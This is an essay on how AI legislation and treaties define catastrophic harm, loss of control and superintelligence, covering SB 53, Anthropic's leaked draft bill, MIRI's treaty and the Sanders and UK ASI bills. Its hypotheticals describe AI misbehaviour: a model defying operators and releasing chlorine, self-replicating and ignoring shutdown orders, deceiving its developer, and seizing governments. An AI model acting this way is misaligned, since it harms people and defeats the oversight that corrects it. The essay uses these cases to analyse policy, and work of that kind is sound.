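California's first attempt, SB 1047, set a threshold for damage in dollars but didn't specify a number of casualties. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version describes weapons that cause "mass casualties", and cyberattacks or autonomous crimes that do at least $500 million of damage. The version that the legislature passed in August 2024 still used "mass casualties" and the $500 million figure, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. If the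 governor had signed it, a judge might have had to decide whether twelve deaths counted as mass casualties.

The 2025 bills also set a minimum number of victims. New York's original RAISE bill covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, describes a draft that required more than 100 victims or more than $1 billion in damages. Exactly 100 victims would have met New York's threshold for people but not California's. By September, California's legislators had lowered the number of victims to more than 50 and kept the dollar figure. New York and Illinois later copied both figures.

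Nobody involved seems to have explained in public why the number is 50 rather than 100 or 10. In a second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Halving the required number of victims isn't on the list, since it widened the definition. It may have been a concession to the bill's supporters in return for the narrowing, but that is a guess.

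The other changes cut what developers have to report, although the change in the death threshold alone makes the bill look stricter. Under the July draft, a loss of control was reportable if it damaged anybody's "rights in money or property", with no minimum sum. Unauthorised access to a model's weights was reportable even if it harmed nobody, and so was a model's deception of its developer, whether or not it showed an increased risk of catastrophe. According to the September analysis, the change limits some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

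A threshold of 50 people or $1 billion also implies an exchange rate of $20 million per victim. The July draft implied $10 million. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules, which is on a similar scale, although SB 53 gives a serious injury the same weight as a death.

The two limits apply separately, however. An accident that seriously injures 45 people and destroys $900 million of property falls short of both, even though it is plainly worse than one that seriously injures 51 people and destroys no property.

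### Fifty, or more than fifty?

In June 2026 a discussion draft in Congress used the same two figures, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* called its definition of catastrophic risk precise. But summaries of these definitions are often less precise. The Future of Privacy Forum gives SB 53's threshold as "50 or more people" and "at least $1 billion". The September committee analysis has the right wording in its detailed description, but its synopsis mentions only deaths. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, about a federal draft with the same figures, also mentions only deaths, and the article itself leaves out the word "seriously".

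| Wording | 50 people killed | 51 seriously injured, none killed | 51 slightly hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | No | Yes | No |
| Future of Privacy Forum: death or serious injury of 50 or more | Yes | Yes | No |
| California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, synopsis: more than 50 deaths | No | No | No |
| Tom's Hardware, headline: 50 deaths | Yes | No | No |
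| Tom's Hardware, article: killing or injuring more than 50 | No | Yes | Yes |

An accident with exactly 50 victims is unlikely, so the first difference will rarely matter. Leaving out serious injuries is a much worse mistake, because many industrial accidents injure far more people than they kill.

### Thirty people on Monday and twenty-five on Tuesday

Suppose a frontier model runs the safety systems at two chemical plants. On Monday it stops obeying its operators and releases chlorine at the first plant, seriously injuring 30 people. Engineers disconnect the model from that plant, but it still runs the other one. On Tuesday it releases chlorine there and seriously injures 25 more.

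The total of 55 is more than 50, but SB 53 also requires the harm to arise from "a single incident". The accident is large enough only if Monday and Tuesday count as one incident.

The two releases could reasonably be counted as one incident, because the same model hurt everyone through the same malfunction and nobody regained full control of it in between. They could also reasonably be counted as two, because they happened on different days, in different places and to different people, and the engineers did end the first one. Most people would call them one incident if they were a minute apart and two if they were a year apart. Yet adding one minute to the gap never seems to turn one incident into two, so the word "single" is open to the same sorites argument that the number 50 avoided.

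SB 53 doesn't define "incident", and courts have had to decide how to count a similar term in insurance policies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers disagreed about whether two planes hitting two towers made one "occurrence" or two, with insurance worth about $3.5 billion for each. Insurers whose policy form defined the word as all losses from one cause, or one series of similar causes, had to pay only once. A jury found two occurrences for nine insurers whose form left the word undefined.

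The July draft had a wider phrase, "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Monday and Tuesday look much more like a single course of conduct than a single incident. That draft required more than 100 victims, so 55 would still have been too few. If the legislature had combined the July phrase with the September number, the chemical plants would probably have qualified. But California's stalking law requires a course of conduct to show "a continuity of purpose", and a court that borrowed that test would face the difficult question of what the model was trying to do.

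A drafter could instead set a time limit, as insurers often do when they treat all the earthquake shocks within a fixed period, such as 72 hours, as one event. That would settle the case of the chemical plants, though the length of the period would also be arbitrary. It wouldn't settle a case specific to software, in which a thousand customers run copies of the same model and each copy injures one person on the same afternoon. The injuries share a cause but happen in a thousand places, and it isn't obvious that anyone would call them a single incident.

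The phrase "single incident" also affects how much more harm an official must foresee before using an emergency power. The federal FRONTIER Act, which keeps the phrase, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose 30 people are already in hospital on Monday night. The Secretary would need to foresee only 21 more victims if a second release would be part of the same incident and Monday's victims count towards the total, but 51 if it would be a new incident.

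### Counting injuries and causes

SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", and other California laws define it differently. The criminal law counts a broken bone as a serious bodily injury, while the workplace safety law generally requires inpatient hospital treatment or an injury as severe as an amputation. If six of the 55 people at the chemical plants broke their wrists while running away and were treated without being admitted to hospital, there would be 55 serious injuries under the criminal definition but 49 under the workplace one. The total may also change over time, because doctors may find lung damage a month later in some patients who seemed well at first.

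The developer's activities must also "materially contribute" to the harm. Suppose eight of the 55 were hurt only because a guard had locked a fire exit. The developer's lawyer would say the guard caused those eight injuries, which leaves 47. The state's lawyer would answer that nobody would have needed the exit if the model had not released the gas. The word "materially" doesn't settle the argument, because it excludes only trivial contributions and leaves the court to decide which ones are trivial.

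New York's original bill set a stricter test for causation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities had to be a "substantial factor" in causing it. A law with those conditions would cover fewer disasters than SB 53, even if the number of victims were the same.

### A sharp number inside a vague clause

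After an accident, investigators can at least find and examine the people these disputes concern. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mostly applies before anybody has been hurt, because it covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm to more than 50 people. The definition sets a numerical threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability, requiring only that the risk be "material."

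A one in two chance of such a disaster is surely material and a one in a trillion chance surely isn't, but one in 10,000 is a borderline case. The definition doesn't specify a period either, so it's unclear whether to count a chance of one in 10,000 each month as that or as about one in 84 over ten years.

The exact number of victims has little effect on a forecast. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an accident hurting at least *n* people is 5% divided by *n*:

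- at least 50 people: 0.100%
- at least 51 people (SB 53): 0.098%
- at least 101 people (the July draft): 0.050%

Changing "50 or more" to "more than 50" shifts the probability by a fiftieth, while the change from the July draft to the final law roughly doubles it. Two competent experts could easily differ by a factor of ten about the 5%. That disagreement would matter far more than the choice between 50 and 100, and no choice of number would resolve it.

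The figure still helps developers see that they should plan for chlorine leaks and not for single broken wrists, but it doesn't make the definition precise.

### What a count misses

A model might copy itself onto thousands of computers in forty countries, ignore every command to stop, and do nothing else. If nobody can find all the copies, people have lost control of the model about as completely as possible, even though it has harmed no one. A developer could still ask whether the copies pose a risk to more than 50 people, but would have to answer without knowing what the copies will do.

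A count also misses lasting losses of control that kill nobody. Suppose a government lets an AI system run its pension records, and after some years officials find that they can neither correct the system nor replace it, because no other copy of the records exists. The system pays some people too little and others too much, but no single incident kills anyone or destroys $1 billion of property. At the chemical plants, 55 people were badly hurt, but engineers could disconnect the model within two days. The chemical plants are much worse by the count, even though people can do less about the pension system.

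Lowering the number doesn't solve this. SB 53's reporting provision on loss of control requires only one injury, and it still didn't cover the breach of Hugging Face.

A supporter of counts can fairly reply that they measure harm and were never meant to define loss of control. Harm is the right thing to measure when deciding how much compensation a company owes. The objection applies to laws that use a count to decide whether anyone may act on a loss of control at all.

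### Anthropic's draft bill

The AI company Anthropic proposed a count for that purpose in a confidential draft bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had been circulating the draft in Congress and that Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) quotes Politico's account of the threshold. The government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm on SB 53's scale, meaning more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

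In June, Anthropic had asked for a less exact standard. Its policy framework would have let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The October draft replaced that standard with a rule.

Mother Jones objected that the government couldn't block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that the bill wouldn't cover AI-powered fraud at all. Other critics focused more on the conditions attached to the number. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, collected their reactions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, called the test an "absurdly high bar". The head of the agency would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent and explain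 in detail why no alternative could prevent it.

The Department of Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department could act on its own written finding, according to CFO Dive.

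Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the figures in a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the figures came directly from California law, that companies would remain liable for smaller harms, and that the government would keep its other tools. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

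The first point is true but doesn't help much. California uses the figures mainly to decide which risks a company must write a plan about, and having to write a plan is much milder than facing a court order. The third point is only partly convincing, because the draft would stop every other federal agency from suspending a model. Cimino said that national security powers and export controls would survive, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) also warns against concluding that the government would have no other legal way to respond.

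Mowshowitz replied that the thresholds had always been a compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and companies that wanted them higher. He thought the breach of Hugging Face showed the result of that compromise, because it came nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, yet any reasonable person would want it reported. The example doesn't count against the draft's reporting rule, which according to Cimino requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. It is a better argument against using the thresholds for the power to block. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. Officials might still have been able to use the power, because the test concerns future harm, but they would have had to rely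 on a forecast every time.

A high threshold is defensible. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and said that limiting the shutdown power might make sense to somebody who didn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. A president could use a vague power against a company he disliked. A numerical threshold and a judge's involvement each give some protection against that.

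Most of the difficulty comes from the word "imminent". Suppose evaluators think there is a one in twenty chance that a model will help someone release a lethal virus within the next two years. Thousands of people might die, so the risk easily meets the threshold of 50 people, yet a judge might well find that the harm is not imminent. Lowering the threshold to five people would make no difference to that case.

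The draft's future was uncertain in early November, when Baker Botts described it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Anthropic had promised to revise the wording on state laws, but had said only that it welcomed discussion of the thresholds.

### The numbers researchers use for global catastrophe

Researchers who study global catastrophes use much larger figures. For its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Ten percent of today's population is about 800 million people, roughly 16 million times SB 53's threshold.

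The organisers chose these numbers so that all the forecasters would answer the same question. If one person took "catastrophe" to mean a bad pandemic and another took it to mean the end of civilisation, nobody could compare their probabilities. Using the same definitions, the forecasters still disagreed. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the 0.38% given by the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record of predicting events).

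The tournament's figures are too high to be useful as triggers in a law, because by the time they were reached there might be no agency left to enforce it. A single airliner crash can exceed SB 53's figure, so that figure is too low to be useful to the researchers.

In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), editors Bostrom and Ćirković left the threshold for a global catastrophe vague. They wrote that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would not qualify, and that one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage would. They saw no need yet for a precise cut-off between those points. That vagueness does no harm in a book, but if a treaty forbade "global catastrophe" on the same terms, a tribunal would have to decide whether a disaster that killed a million people counted.

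## When has humanity as a whole lost control?

Instruments that refer to "humanity" leave it unclear when humanity has lost control, because the word can mean every person, most people, the institutions that act for people, or the species as a single agent. Under all four readings, humanity has lost control if an AI system kills everybody, but the readings differ on many lesser disasters. California's threshold of more than 50 victims is arbitrary, but it does specify how many people must be harmed, unlike a collective term such as "humanity".

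A draft treaty and a bill before the US Congress both use the word to define artificial superintelligence (ASI), the kind of AI system they would prohibit. Both definitions concern what a system can do, so somebody would have to apply them before any disaster happened.

### A draft treaty on the destruction of humanity

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, has drafted a treaty to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI) worldwide. The draft is on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty defines ASI as any AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

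The treaty's preamble warns of "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor", and later of human extinction. A government could cite those words to argue that the "destruction" of humanity means killing every person. A system that could kill all but 5,000 people would then not be ASI, which MIRI can hardly have wanted. But people also call an army destroyed when it can no longer fight, though many of its soldiers are still alive. On that reading, a system could destroy humanity by ending organised society, even if millions of people survived.

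The word "could" is also hard to apply. Whether a system could destroy humanity depends on what equipment it can access and who is trying to stop it, and inspectors cannot test this directly.

MIRI's draft treaty avoids much of this difficulty by requiring the parties to presume that a developer is trying to create ASI if it breaks the treaty's limits without authorisation from the treaty's international agency. Most of those limits concern computing power, which an inspector can measure without having to decide whether 5,000 survivors would amount to humanity. The definition of ASI still matters, because the treaty also covers activities that "substantially increase the risk" of somebody creating ASI, and the parties can add to the list of such activities. A government that objected to an addition could dispute what counts as ASI.

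### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. A system can qualify as ASI through either its general cognitive ability or its ability to bring about a particular disaster. The sponsors described both criteria differently on the two dates.

| Description | General ability | Particular disaster |
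|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so | "disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" |
| Press release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | "capacity to overthrow human governments" |
| Press release, 23 September | Exceeds human performance "across most domains" | "destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government" |

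The first row comes from Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*; the second from *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office; and the third from the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the later release.

The bill's text seems close to the later release. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The Associated Press, which received the bill before other news organisations, described the second kind of system in almost the same way in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times,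 2026).

Four changes stand out. Matching human performance no longer seems to be enough, and "most domains" has replaced "a broad range". "Destruction" now appears beside "disempowerment", which rules out the silly argument that dead people haven't been disempowered. The sponsors' description also no longer includes "undermining". A court would go by the bill's own words rather than a press release, but dropping "undermining" would be an improvement, because a chatbot that produces convincing lies about an election arguably undermines the US government, and nobody would call it superintelligent.

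The phrase that begins "including by" can be read in two ways. It may mean that overthrowing the US government is one way a system might disempower humanity, in which case a prosecutor would still have to show that humanity as a whole would end up disempowered. Or it may mean that overthrowing the US government counts as disempowering humanity. The word "by" favours the first reading. *Federal Land Bank v. Bismarck Lumber* (1941) gives the second some support, because the Supreme Court treated what follows "including" as an illustration of the general term before it. On the second reading, the bill would treat one country's institutions as standing for everybody's, although Americans are about 4% of the world's population. The release of 3 September referred to "human governments", which would have included those of other countries.

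The part about general ability also contains a collective term. "Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of an average adult, the best expert in each field, or thousands of experts working together. A system might beat the average adult in most domains years before it beat the experts. Applying "most domains" also involves counting domains, and it isn't obvious whether medicine is one domain or several.

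Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This may well be right about the bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The objection is much weaker against the bill's wording about humanity, since the sponsors don't claim that any existing system could disempower humanity.

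The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Landes gives its numbers as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

### Four readings of "humanity"

"Humanity has lost control" can be a distributive or a collective statement. A distributive statement about a group is true because of something true of each member, as with "the jurors are tired". "The jury is divided" is collective, because it couldn't be true of any one juror.

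On the *every-person* reading, humanity as a whole has lost control when each human being has lost it. The *most-people* reading requires only that a majority, or nearly everyone, has. Both readings are distributive, and both are awkward when applied to control over an AI system, because hardly anyone has ever been able to switch off a frontier model and so almost no one has that control to lose. They work better for "disempowerment", because almost everyone has some power over where they live, what work they do and how they vote.

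On the *institutional* reading, humanity loses control when governments, courts, armies and companies can no longer act effectively on people's behalf. This fits the way people control other powerful machines. For example, citizens rely on a regulator to stop a dangerous reactor.

On the *single-agent* reading, humanity itself makes decisions and can lose the ability to carry them out. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent if it forms beliefs and aims as a group and acts on them. A company can meet those conditions. Humanity probably doesn't, because no procedure turns the views of 8 billion people into one decision. If so, humanity can't lose control on this reading, because it never had any. A drafter could reply that humanity might lose its potential to organise itself, but then she should write "potential" into the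 definition.

### Freeing people one at a time

The sorites argument, which moves from a clear case to an absurd one by tiny steps, shows how easily people shift between these readings. Suppose an AI system has taken over the world and nobody can refuse its orders. A person counts as powerless here if she can't refuse them.

1. If all 8 billion people are powerless, humanity is powerless.
2. For any number *n* above zero, if humanity is powerless when *n* people are, it is also powerless when *n* − 1 people are.
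3. Therefore humanity is powerless when nobody is.

The second premise looks plausible at every stage, but for different reasons. At the first stage, the system overlooks one lighthouse keeper, who goes on living as he likes. It seems pedantic to say that humanity is therefore no longer powerless. Anyone who finds this pedantic is using the most-people reading, because on the every-person reading the premise is already false.

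Suppose the system has released nearly half the world's people. If "most people" means more than half, the premise fails when the number of powerless people falls from 4,000,000,001 to 4,000,000,000. Someone who finds that cutoff absurd may be using "most" loosely. She may also have switched to the institutional reading, under which it makes no difference who is free while the system still runs every government.

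Near the end, only 1,000 people are powerless. It is hard to believe that humanity as a whole is still powerless at that point, unless those 1,000 are the presidents, generals and engineers who would have to act against the system. That exception depends on the institutional reading again. On that reading, it is much less plausible that one more person never makes a difference, because people in institutions aren't interchangeable like grains of sand. Freeing one more person might change nothing, or it might free the general whose troops can cut the power.

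A drafter could therefore avoid much of the puzzle, but not all of it, by choosing one reading and keeping to it. "Nearly everyone" would still be vague, and so would "effectively" in a definition based on institutions.

### Freeing states one at a time

A treaty drafter might prefer to count states. The United Nations has 193 members, so the argument has only 193 steps, and each is too big to accept without scrutiny. Suppose every government has lost the ability to stop a system, and then governments recover it one by one. If the first is the government of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, humanity as a whole may seem no better off, but that judgment relies on the most-people reading. If the first is the government of the country where the system's computers are, it may be able to switch the system off for everybody, and humanity would then have regained control after a single step.

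A majority of states can also represent a small minority of people. The 97 least populous of the UN's 193 members have well under a tenth of the world's population, while the ten most populous have more than half.

Treaty drafters have dealt with this before when deciding how many countries must join before a treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names 44 states that must all ratify it. The Paris Agreement required 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. An ASI treaty could likewise define loss of control by reference to the states that host most of the world's AI chips, though it would need a way to update the list of states.

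### When a few people keep control

In another hypothetical case, six directors of an AI company order their most powerful model to seize control of every government. It succeeds, and it obeys them completely. Everybody else has to do what the directors say.

This isn't a loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because someone still controls the system. Humanity hasn't been disempowered on the every-person reading either, since six of its members have more power than anyone in history. On the most-people reading, it plainly has been. It has also been disempowered on the institutional reading, unless the directors' own company counts as an institution that acts for people, which seems doubtful. On the single-agent reading, someone could even argue that humanity can now act as a single agent for the first time.

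| What happens | Every person | Most people | Institutions | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system rules everybody | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if humanity was ever an agent |
| Six directors rule everybody else through it | No | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| It runs every government but leaves private life alone | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes, if humanity was ever an agent |
| It overthrows only the US government | No | No | No, unless that government stands for all | No |

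The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act seems to cover the directors' model however they use it, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on who gives the orders. That matches the sponsors' purpose. In their release of 23 September, Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". This breadth suits a prohibition, but a law on responding to emergencies should probably separate human misuse from rogue AI, since officials would arrest the six directors and shut down a runaway system.

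Researchers have often chosen wording that tolerates a few exceptions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems would seek power and disempower "~all" of humanity, where the tilde means "roughly". An outcome would still count if it missed the overlooked lighthouse keeper. Six exceptions would also be few enough, but the case of the six directors doesn't count because their system does what they tell it to, and Carlsmith was concerned with systems that seek power in ways nobody intended.

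The tilde does little harm in a forecast, because very few of the scenarios Carlsmith had in mind would end with an AI system ruling almost enough people to meet the definition. If a statute used the tilde, a court would have to decide what it meant. The number of people outside the AI system's control could be as high as 80 million, nearly the population of Germany, if "roughly all" means 99%, or 8 million if it means 99.9%.

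### Experts' answers to two wordings

Surveys of AI researchers show that wording can change the answers even when the outcome described stays the same. The research group AI Impacts asked some researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It asked others for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome.

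In the 2022 survey, the median answer was 5% to the first question and 10% to the second, which 162 people answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
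| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

These medians are in the wrong order. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable than extinction caused by AI advances in general. Different people answered the two questions, but chance is an unlikely explanation because both surveys produced the same medians.

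The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a similar mistake in 1983. People thought a flood that drowned a thousand Americans was less likely than a Californian earthquake followed by such a flood, presumably because the earthquake made the flood easier to imagine. Mentioning a loss of control may likewise make extinction easier to imagine. Some researchers may instead have taken the inability to control AI as given and estimated only what would follow from it. The effect may also be smaller than the difference between the medians, since people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and the means differ by only about three percentage points.

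All these questions combine extinction with disempowerment, which is a more serious problem for a drafter. One researcher who answers 5% may be thinking almost entirely of extinction, and another of a world in which people live comfortably but decide nothing. A legislator who cites the 5% to support a ban on systems that could "destroy" humanity doesn't know how much of it refers to extinction.

### What philosophers would tell a drafter

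Suppose a statute applies when "humanity has lost its power to an AI system", and the system rules 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people. Philosophers have proposed three main ways to understand borderline cases like this, and each has different implications for how to draft the statute.

*Epistemicists* think that the statement is either true or false and that nobody can know which. Timothy Williamson defends this view in *Vagueness* (1994). He argues that the way people use a word fixes an exact boundary, but by a process too complicated for anyone to trace. He compares our ignorance to that of someone looking at a crowd in a stadium. If she guesses the exact number of spectators, she may be right, but she doesn't know it, because she could easily have been wrong. Similarly, a small difference in how people used "humanity" could have moved its boundary, so a correct belief about a case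 near the boundary would be a lucky guess.

If Williamson is right, the drafter shouldn't expect a committee of experts to discover where the line is. She can enact a new line that people can know, or keep the vague word and make sure nothing important depends on cases near its boundary. The usual objection is that the view is hard to believe, because it implies that ordinary English already determines whether the line falls at, say, 5,312,409,877 people or one more.

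*Supervaluationists* think that the statement may be neither true nor false. Kit Fine developed this view in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). On his account, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Each way of making "humanity is powerless" precise draws the line at some number, so the second premise of the sorites argument is false on all of them, and therefore false. But different ways draw the line at different numbers, so no statement that it falls at a particular number is true.

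This is the most useful of the three theories for a drafter, because she can turn it into a rule of interpretation. A criminal prohibition could apply only if humanity would lose its power on every acceptable reading of the word. It would then cover a system that could bring the whole world under its rule, but not one that could overthrow only the US government. A duty to warn the authorities could apply if humanity would lose its power on at least one acceptable reading, which would cover the case of the six directors. This second rule goes beyond Fine's theory, under which a statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable reading. Both rules also depend on which readings are acceptable, and because that is vague too, the drafter would do better to list them.

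The third group of philosophers think that truth comes in degrees. Kenton Machina argued for this in *Truth, Belief, and Vagueness* (1976), using a logic in which a statement can have any value from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Suppose, for simplicity, that the truth of "humanity is powerless" falls evenly as people go free. If 5 billion of 8 billion people are powerless, its value is 0.625. Each step of the sorites argument then falls short of complete truth by only one part in 8 billion, but over 8 billion steps these shortfalls add up and take the value from 1 to 0.

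A drafter could use degrees for anything that itself comes in degrees, such as the size of a fine or how often inspectors visit. But a system is either running or not, so for shutdown orders she would have to choose a value at which the power to issue them begins. A value of 0.9 would set the threshold at 7.2 billion people, which is again a count.

### Collective terms in international criminal law

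International courts have applied collective terms without setting numerical thresholds for them. Under the 1998 Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a crime against humanity must be part of "a widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population". "Population" is a collective term, like "humanity", and the statute sets no minimum number of victims.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia explained this language in *Kunarac* (2002), an appeal by three Bosnian Serb soldiers convicted of crimes that included the rape and enslavement of women and girls. It held that "widespread" refers to the scale of the attack and the number of victims, while "systematic" refers to how organised the violence is and how unlikely it is to have happened at random. Prosecutors have to show that the attacker targeted enough people, or targeted them in such a way, that the attack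 was on the population and not on a few people picked at random, but they don't have to show that he targeted the whole population.

The word "or" means that something organised can qualify even if the numbers are small. A drafter could use the same structure and refer to a "widespread or irreversible" loss of control. A system that cut off half a continent for a week might then qualify as widespread, and one that permanently took over a single small country might qualify as irreversible.

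Genocide is a closer comparison because it concerns the destruction of a group. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines it by a list of acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". The same tribunal interpreted "in part" in *Krstić* (2004), the appeal of a Bosnian Serb general convicted over the July 1995 Srebrenica massacre, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys. The judges held that the part must be substantial enough for its loss to affect the group as a whole, rejecting a literal reading under which one person could be enough.

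The judges decided whether part of a group was substantial by looking at its size and significance. Size comes first, both in absolute terms and as a share of the group, but a smaller part may qualify if it is emblematic of the group or essential to its survival. About 40,000 Muslims were living in Srebrenica before it fell, only 2% or 3% of those in Bosnia. The judges still found this part substantial because the town's location made it strategically important to both sides, and because the UN had declared it a safe area, so its fall would show other Bosnian Muslims that they had no protection. In 2007 the International Court of Justice took a similar approach in Bosnia's case against Serbia.

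Three percent of humanity would be about 240 million people, fewer than live in the United States. The *Krstić* approach would therefore give a court some reason to treat the fall of the US government as a disaster for humanity, especially if other countries relied on that government to stop the system. But the definitions of ASI lack the Convention's words "in whole or in part". A defence lawyer would argue that legislators who wrote "humanity" without "in part" meant all of humanity. The sponsors of the American bill and MIRI could prevent that argument by adding "in whole or in substantial part".

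The approach also takes time. The appeal judgment in *Krstić* came almost nine years after the massacre, and the judges were assessing past events involving a known group in a known place. A regulator applying the same test to an AI model that has not yet been trained would have to predict which people the model could overpower and how much everyone else would depend on them.

When the United States made genocide a federal crime, Congress defined "substantial part" as a part of such numerical significance that losing it "would cause the destruction of the group as a viable entity" within the country. The definition sets no number because the size that matters depends on what the rest of the group needs to survive. Congress could define the disempowerment of humanity in a similar way, by whether the people outside the system's power could still govern themselves and take back what the system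 controls.

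## Do definitions by capacity avoid the boundary problem?

Definitions by capacity avoid only part of the boundary problem. They don't depend on a minimum number of victims, and officials can apply them before anyone is hurt. But drafters have to decide whose capacity matters and what those people must still be able to do, how quickly and how reliably. Any of those decisions can create new borderline cases.

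### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

A bill in the British Parliament defines ASI by what a system could do to the state. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it drafted the text with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026.

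ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an ASI system as an AI system that can do serious damage to the UK's security because it has the capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" as they exercise their functions. These authorities are the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and police forces.

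That list is closed. It leaves out Parliament, the courts, the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and every private company, including AI developers. A system that could stop all the courts from sitting would not be ASI for that reason alone. It might qualify indirectly, because police in England and Wales could not then get the magistrate's permission they need to hold most suspects for more than 36 hours.

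Despite its title, the bill doesn't require a system to have superhuman intelligence to count as ASI. It defines an AI system as any system that can adapt its behaviour "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers", and it sets no minimum computing power. A fairly unintelligent but adaptable computer worm would therefore count as ASI if it could disable the country's military communications.

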